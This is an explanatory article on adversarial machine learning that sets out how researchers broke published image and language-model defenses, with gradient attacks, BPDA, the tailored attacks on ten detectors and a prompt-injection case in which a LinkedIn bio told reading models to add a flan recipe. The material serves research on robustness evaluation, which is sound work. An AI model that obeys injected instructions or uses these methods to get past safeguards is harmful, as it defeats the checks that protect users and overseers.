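# How researchers broke published AI defenses, and what a state-of-the-art claim needs

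## Adversarial inputs, threat models and adaptive attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. In many of these attacks, the attacker sends the model an input, such as an image or a message, designed to make it give a wrong or forbidden output, without tampering with the computer that runs the model. A defense is a published technique meant to stop such inputs. A defense that protects a released or deployed system is usually called a safeguard.

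Researchers have proposed many defenses over the past decade, and most have done badly when other researchers attacked them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) fully or partly broke seven of nine image defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve language-model defenses, most with reported attack success near zero. In both cases, the defenses' developers had run their own tests, but these were weaker than what a determined attacker would have tried.

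### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an invisible change to an image could make a network give almost any answer, and that the altered image often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different pictures. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Textbooks such as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023)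 still reprint the pair of images.

Language models brought two further kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce output its developer forbids. Nasr and colleagues describe a harmless early case in which developers switched off web browsing by adding a short line to a model's standing instructions, and users soon learned to switch it back on by typing a line of their own.

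In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who targets the user by hiding instructions in data the model will process, such as a web page or an email. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence in the data can work as an instruction. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn biography asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a full recipe. According to the Daily Dot, Mattis said the message was not a parody and that the recruiter had confirmed it. The same technique can do serious damage when the model can send emails or delete files.

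### Threat models and how researchers keep score

An attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the defense's threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. If the threat model limits changes to a certain size, someone who fools the defended model with a larger change may have learned something useful, but has not broken the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim of robustness.

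The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve. For some systems only one kind of error matters. A malware author, for example, gains only when the detector passes a malicious program as harmless. A threat model also limits how the attacker may change the input. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation bound, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. Under the most common measure of change, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A typical bound is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

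Numerical distance is a crude stand-in for what people notice. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel is imperceptible but produces a large numerical distance. They also doubt that many real attackers could edit pixels inside a system's data stream, since anyone with that access could simply change the model's answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited, but reply that a model which fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. The narrow test can therefore expose a weak defense, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a defense is strong.

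Language-model tests have no natural $\epsilon$, because changing a few words can completely change a sentence's meaning. Researchers instead restrict where the attacker may write. In one common set-up, the attacker may add text only to the data that accompanies a task, and succeeds if the model outputs a fixed, harmless phrase instead of the answer.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's score for every possible next word and those who see only the finished text. A threat model may also set a query budget, which caps the number of tries. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse.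 According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly classifies attackers by goals, capabilities, access and knowledge.

For classifiers, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For language models, it is more often the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. Defenders want high robust accuracy and a low ASR.

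Both scores reflect only the attacks that testers ran, and the way testers combine results from several attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can use both. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each input across all attacks, then average over inputs. They also ask testers to report accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a defense can gain robustness by making the model less accurate on them.

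### The attacker's problem and projected gradient descent

With white-box access, finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make it large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

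$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad \mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. One can picture $\mathcal{S}$ as a small box around the original image, with one dimension per pixel value.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a one-step answer, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction:

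$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes suffice using a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker raises each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. The total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum rises by roughly 1,050 times the average weight size. The effects of random noise of the same size largely cancel out. When they tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

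For a linear model this single step is the best possible attack. A deep network bends, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the time the attacker reaches the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the direction again before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

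In words:

1. Start from a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Run the current image $x^t$ through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back into the box (the operation $\Pi$): if a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value. Clip anything that has left the valid range for pixels.
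5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 0.500, with a bound of 0.031 and a step of 0.010. For simplicity, the attack starts at the original value. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 0.510, 0.520 and then 0.530. The next step would take it to 0.540, but the projection returns it to 0.531. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down.

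PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the box, but Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence that it comes close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist. The conjecture also doesn't help a tester whose gradients are useless. Some defenses cause this problem, leaving PGD without a direction to follow even though adversarial examples remain in the box. Athalye and colleagues call this flaw obfuscated gradients.

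Text is harder to search with gradients because there is no small step from one word to the next. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend methods that change the text directly, including attacks written by people.

### Why a defense faces its strongest permitted attacker

Few real attackers have both a model's weights and the code of its defense, but researchers usually assume that attackers know at least how the defense works. This assumption follows a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Modern cryptography relies on the same principle, making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret.

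Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers newly generated for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a model more robust. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for defenses that, like cryptography, would take more computation to break than current technology can provide. A day's work on a cluster of graphics processors falls far short of that. A company whose actual attackers have less money and patience can say so in its threat model, but its claim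 then covers only those attackers. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of one spam filter with secret weights will look quite different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision.

The other reason for the strict standard is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no permitted method does. No number of failed attacks can establish that. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists, but it may also mean that the search was too weak or that the attack code had a mistake, which Carlini and colleagues say is very common. Running more random trials does not help much either. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for that input deliberately.

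For some networks, researchers can prove mathematically that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a given image. Such a proof covers only the images that have been checked, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the computation is often intractable even for networks of modest size.

### Static attack sets and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a fixed list of attack inputs, written before the defense being tested or without regard to it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of how the defense works and is limited only by the threat model.

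Suppose a recruiter installs a filter that discards any profile containing the word "recipe". The filter scores perfectly on a list of a hundred old prompt injections that all ask for recipes. An attacker who knows the rule can get past the filter by asking for cooking instructions instead. The score accurately measured how well the filter handled past attackers, but not how well it would handle one who knows the rule.

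A tester can run a powerful optimisation attack such as PGD with its standard settings and still not have tested adaptively, because other researchers designed and tuned that attack against other models. Carlini and colleagues call surviving non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They ask testers to work out why existing attacks might fail against the particular defense and to change the attack accordingly, for example by giving it a different loss function to maximise. The attack must also run against the whole system, including any filter placed in front of the model. If the defenders then repair the defense, the attacker gets to study the repaired version too.

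Researchers still use static sets partly because they take few resources to run. Nasr and colleagues attribute the sets' popularity in language-model research to a lack of effective automated attacks and to the large amount of resources needed to run the existing ones. An adaptive attack takes skilled people and time, and its result depends partly on who carries it out.

### Who does this work

People often call these re-evaluations academic, which describes their methods and venues better than their authors' employers. Athalye and colleagues worked at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, when they published their 2018 paper in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference. The 2019 guidelines came from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. The 2025 paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside ETH Zürich, Northeastern University and several smaller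 organisations. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three, first at Berkeley, then at Google Brain, then at Anthropic. The work is academic because its authors publish their methods for others to check. Athalye and colleagues, for example, released their re-implementation of every defense they studied and the code for each attack.

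## Ten detectors of adversarial images, 2017

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested ten schemes for detecting adversarial images and got past all of them. A year earlier, they had broken a defense called defensive distillation. When they attacked the detectors, they found the same flaw that had made distillation look strong.

### The precedent: defensive distillation

An image classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Its last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed dividing the logits $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, during training:

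$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains one network at, say, $T = 100$ and records its probabilities for every training image. A second network of the same size then trains on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, also at $T = 100$. A badly written 7 might have the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1", and Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image. The defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1 before using it.

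Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with one attack, which uses gradients to pick out influential pixels and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, and said this explained the improvement. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

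The flaw was the tiny gradients, an early case of obfuscated gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained that same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that training a network with its logits divided by 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, which offsets the division. In their copy of the defense, the combined size of the logits averaged 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. At temperature 1, logits that large push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

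Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. It now made the network classify 96.4% of digits as a wrong digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reported stronger attacks that succeeded on every distilled network they tried, under three different measures of distance. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a repaired variant and conceded that attackers could now evade the original.

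### Three attackers, three questions

No defense could reliably classify adversarial images correctly, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took the ten schemes from the first seven papers to propose detection and tested them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. This tests whether the detector can recognise images produced by a strong attack. Many of the original tests used weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which was designed for speed. If a detector fails the zero-knowledge test, there is no need to try an attacker who knows about it.

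A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and its weights, and looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeds if such an image exists within a small distance of the original and the attacker can find it.

The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data and makes images that fool the copy, hoping they also fool the original. The test shows whether keeping the weights secret would be enough to protect the detector. It is informative only if the detector has stopped the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one, because otherwise those two results already show how an attacker with intermediate knowledge would do.

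Carlini and Wagner used an attack that searches for the nearest image that works, with no fixed bound on the perturbation. A 100% success rate therefore means little without the distance from the original image. They measured that distance with the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. A useful detector should force the attacker to move much farther from the original.

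### What happened to the ten

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their developers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner don't say which detectors make up each total, but they do report individual results.

| How the scheme works | Attacker unaware of it | Attack tailored to it |
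|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success; average distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | 100% success; distance 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
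| Classifier restricted to the main principal components | No result given | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No result given |
| Statistical test on a batch of images | Missed batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No result given |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
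| Disagreement under random dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST | No increase in distance |

A detector's false alarm rate matters as much as the share of adversarial images it catches. When Carlini and Wagner tried the first two schemes on CIFAR-10, the schemes had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Their developers had not claimed that the schemes worked on CIFAR-10.

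Some developers mistook a quirk of MNIST for a general property of adversarial images. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those along which the training images vary most to those along which they vary least. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial digits made unusually heavy use of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect and traced it to the way MNIST's creators had centred each digit in a larger frame, which left the border pixels almost always at exactly zero. The last patterns consisted mostly of these border pixels, which ordinary attacks changed slightly. The signal disappears if an attacker leaves those pixels unchanged, and it never appeared in the CIFAR-10 photographs.

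The similarity detector scores how closely an image resembles training images with the same label, and flags low scores. It failed on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image scored higher than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

### One attack worked through

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the digit classifier. They made adversarial versions of the training images, gave them this label, and trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds ordinary and one-third adversarial images. In their own MNIST tests, the network flagged over 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method and about 84% of those made with the pixel-picking attack used on distillation.

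These tests gave the attacker access to the defended network's weights, but the attacks were weak. Even so, a network trained only on fast-gradient images flagged fewer than 10% of the images from the pixel-picking attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time. In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged newer work showing that optimisation-based attacks could defeat the scheme, though they needed more computation.

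Zhitao Gong, Wenlu Wang and Wei-Shinn Ku trained a separate network to label images as clean or adversarial, without changing the classifier. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a detector of this design was sensitive to the size of the perturbations in its training set and did especially badly on smaller perturbations.

To give both detectors a better chance, Carlini and Wagner trained them on images from their own, stronger attack. The detectors then caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not try to evade them.

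The tailored attack starts from the method that had beaten distillation. PGD looks for the highest loss inside a fixed box, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. It minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $Z$ is the list of logits. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this loss relative to the distance between the images, and the attack tries several values to find a good one.

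Grosse's scheme needs no further change. "Adversarial" is one of the labels the new network chooses between, so an image that it labels a 3 has also passed the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance rose by 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. If the distance were spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, each pixel would change by about 21 of the 256 brightness levels, up from about 19.

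Gong's scheme has two networks, so Carlini and Wagner joined them into a single function $G$ with one extra class. For the ordinary classes, $G$ keeps the classifier's own logits. The extra class, "adversarial", gets the score

$$s = (1 + d) \cdot m$$

where $m$ is the classifier's highest logit and $d$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image.

Suppose the classifier's top logit is 8, for the label 3, and the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra class scores $(1 + 0.5) \times 8 = 12$, which beats 8, so $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the attacker lowers the detector's logit to $-0.25$, the extra class scores only 6, and $G$ outputs "3". Whenever the top logit is positive, $G$ outputs an ordinary label only if the detector has passed the image. The attacker can therefore run the same attack on $G$ as on any classifier, and one search fools both networks. The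 attack succeeded on every digit, at an average distance of 2.31.

Hiding the weights did not help either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data between attacker and defender, and the attacker trained a separate copy of Grosse's network to build the adversarial images. These images fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, the same rate as without any defense, and were only 4% further from the originals. The schemes in the study that relied on a second network or extra layers did worst. Detectors for language models failed in the same way in 2025.

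### Why the obvious loss function flattered the detectors

$G$ worked against Gong's scheme partly because Carlini and Wagner had built $G$ from logits, which change fairly steadily as the image changes. The dropout detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, showed what happens without that steadiness. It runs an image through the network many times, each time with different randomly chosen units switched off (dropout), and flags the image if the predictions vary too much.

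Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious approach, replacing the detector's logit in $G$ with this measure of variation. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that it was robust.

The variation caused trouble because it comes from probabilities. Near the original image, the probability of the wrong label is almost zero and barely changes. Close to the point where the label flips, it changes very fast. In their earlier work on an undefended classifier, Carlini and Wagner had measured average gradients of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly 500,000 times larger. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when it makes the attack favor changing the label over keeping the distance small. They had also tried the same loss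 formula with logits and with probabilities. For the hardest target labels on MNIST, one version of the attack succeeded every time with logits but only 18% of the time with probabilities.

To beat the dropout detector, they fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, producing several ordinary networks. They then added up the networks' logit-based losses and searched for an image that every network would give the target label. When all the networks give the same label, the predictions vary little and the detector passes the image. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

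### What the detectors still achieved

Dropout was the only scheme that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On MNIST, evading it took changes that were nearly large enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

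The study also did not fully match the original defenses. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes because the developers had not released their code, even when asked. They tested one scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although its developers had evaluated it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They also found the inner-layer detector very hard to train.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues introduced that detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They had already attacked it jointly with their classifier, using a weighted sum of the two losses. At some weightings the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector against an adapting version of this attack and reported that it stayed above 70% accuracy at every weighting, where guessing would score 50%. Their attacker could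 change each pixel value by at most one brightness level.

Carlini and Wagner describe breaking the detector as ordinarily trained, so their result doesn't settle the claim about the retrained version. Metzen and colleagues offered two explanations for the retrained version's better score. Retraining may have left fewer images that fool both networks, which would be a real gain in robustness, or it may only have made those images harder for a gradient-based attack to find.

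## Nine image defenses from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), looking for adversarial images that gradient-based attacks had missed. Of the thirteen defense papers at the conference, these nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, using the threat model that each defense's developers had chosen. The work won a best paper award at ICML, another large machine learning conference.

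The developers had put serious effort into testing their defenses. Athalye and colleagues estimated that evaluation filled about half of most of the papers. Before trying new attacks, Athalye's team reproduced each defense's original result against the original, weaker attack, and they later showed the developers their findings. One of their copies of the defenses was still wrong, and the mistake took two years to come out.

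### Three ways to lose a gradient

Suppose a defense adds a step $d$ in front of a classifier $c$. To attack the pair with gradients, the attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the loss through both of them. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J_d(x)^\top \; \nabla_u L(c(u), y)\Big|_{u = d(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient of the undefended classifier at the processed image $d(x)$, and it usually causes no trouble. The gradient is lost in the matrix $J_d(x)$, which describes how much each output of the defense changes when a pixel changes slightly.

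Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. A defense shatters gradients when it contains an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable. Pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 both round to 0.7, for example, so the computed derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Gradients are stochastic when the defense makes random choices. The attacker can compute a gradient for one set of random choices, but the defense will make new ones when it classifies the finished image.

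Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long loop, feeding the output of each pass into the next. The chain rule multiplies one factor per pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 come to about 0.00003 and a hundred factors of 1.1 come to almost 14,000, and the attacker can't get a usable step from either.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Developers' own result | Result under the new attack |
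|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | Over 60% on ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | Their adaptive attack never succeeded | 2% on CIFAR-10 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Tested with a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 | 0% on a faulty copy; 0.1% on a correct one |
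| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% on ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% on CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time on MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | About 50% on CIFAR-10 | No reduction |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 16% on CIFAR-10, at about half the usual bound | No reduction |

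Some of the defenses listed as completely broken kept some accuracy. PixelDefend kept 9%, and thermometer encoding kept 30%, which came from the adversarial training that its developers had combined with it. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, trains a classifier on adversarial images that an attack such as PGD generates during training. It leaves the gradients usable, and Athalye and colleagues could not break it at all. They tested only two of the other defenses in combination with it, so the table gives little evidence about such combinations. In those two tests, PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training, and thermometer encoding made it worse.

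Cascade adversarial training, a related method, also kept its published score, but that score was only 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training reaches over 70%. Its developers had run a strong optimisation attack before publishing, so the score was not inflated.

### Shattered gradients: thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behavior of neural networks, in which many tiny changes add up. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to break up that linearity by changing how the network receives its pixels. Instead of one number, each pixel value $x$ becomes a row of $l$ on-off switches:

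$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A pixel of 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its code is 1111110000. The code stays the same if the pixel moves to 0.65 or 0.69. The code's derivative is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where the code jumps and the derivative is undefined. Differentiating the whole system doesn't show an attacker which way to move the pixel.

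Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on these codes, so they designed an attack for discrete inputs, called logit-space projected gradient ascent. They also used it to train the network adversarially. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00%, the previous best, to 79.16%.

Athalye and colleagues used a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, so the loss is always the true one, but swaps in a smooth substitute $g$ when computing the gradient:

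$$\nabla_x L \approx J_g(x)^\top \; \nabla_u L(c(u), y)\Big|_{u = d(x)}, \qquad g \approx d$$

For thermometer encoding, the substitute is

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

A pixel of 0.66 now becomes 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0. The paper gives the relation between the two codes as $\tau(x)_k = \mathrm{floor}(\hat\tau(x)_k)$, which must be a slip, because rounding these numbers down gives ten zeros. Rounding them up gives the correct code, 1111110000, so the identity should use the ceiling. The mistake does not affect the attack, which uses only the slope of $\hat\tau$.

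That slope is 1 for the first six entries, which are switched on, and 0 for the last four. The attacker adds up the classifier's gradients for those six entries to get a gradient for the pixel. PGD brightens the pixel if the sum is positive and darkens it if the sum is negative.

This is a crude guide. It ignores the seventh entry, the next to switch on as the pixel gets brighter. Also, under a bound of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can only reach 0.691, so with ten levels its code cannot change, whatever the gradient is. But a pixel of 0.68 can cross 0.7, and an image has many pixels close to a threshold. The substitute only has to give the right direction often enough for the loss to rise over many steps.

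Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy against its developers' attack at a bound of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that bound and to 1% at the smaller bound of 0.015, which left no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. For the version with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the claimed 80% and then reduced it to 30%, well below the 50% or so that adversarial training achieves alone. They attributed the loss to training against the weaker attack, which had not made the network resistant to a stronger one.

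### JPEG compression, quilting and nearest neighbors

Many defenses try to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier. Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five such input transformations. The three simpler ones were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The best versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet.

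A JPEG-compressed photograph looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can use $g(x) = x$ as the substitute. In this "straight-through" estimate, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, the forward pass compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward pass skips that step. The matrix $J_g$ is the identity, so the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the compressed image unchanged. The same substitute works for the reduced brightness levels. Cropping and rescaling are differentiable, so the attacker only has to deal with the random choice of crop.

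Quilting and pixel-filling are both random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with the averaging method they used on randomised defenses. Using the smallest perturbation Guo's team had considered, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest transformation and made the model give every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Guo's team had stressed the value of hiding the random choices from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues say in a footnote that the defense may be stronger when the attacker lacks full information about the quilting process, but they did not test this.

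The third defense with shattered gradients used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), though Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who had studied it, said they did not intend it as a defense. LID estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an input, using the distances from the input to its nearest neighbors in the network's inner layers. It was higher for existing adversarial images than for ordinary ones, so it could be used to detect adversarial images. But Ma's team had argued that it was hard to evade, because an attack that tried to lower the LID score and change the label together succeeded 0% of the time.

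That attack failed because the gradient shows how to move relative to the current nearest neighbors, but other images become the nearest as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues dropped the LID term, ignoring the detector, and made adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Within a bound of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as harmless, compared with 98% of untouched ones. LID thus failed against what Carlini and Wagner had called a zero-knowledge attacker.

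### "Computationally impossible"

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that needs no retraining. It resizes each image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position within a border of zeros to make it 331 by 331. Size and position can combine in 12,528 ways. The random steps hardly reduced ordinary accuracy, as an Inception-v3 classifier still got 97.3% right on images it had always classified correctly without them. Combined with adversarial training, the defense came second out of 107 in a competition that tested it against 156 attacks.

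Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the randomisation. The strongest attack would account for every pattern at once, but they called this "computationally impossible" and added that the search might not converge. Instead, they tested an attacker who had to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. Against Inception-v3, this set-up reduced accuracy to 32.8% with the fast gradient sign method and to 62.9% with Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack.

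These results already hinted that more patterns would do more damage. The iterative attack left accuracy at 97.4% when it used one fixed pattern, but using 21 patterns made the defense misclassify about a third of the images.

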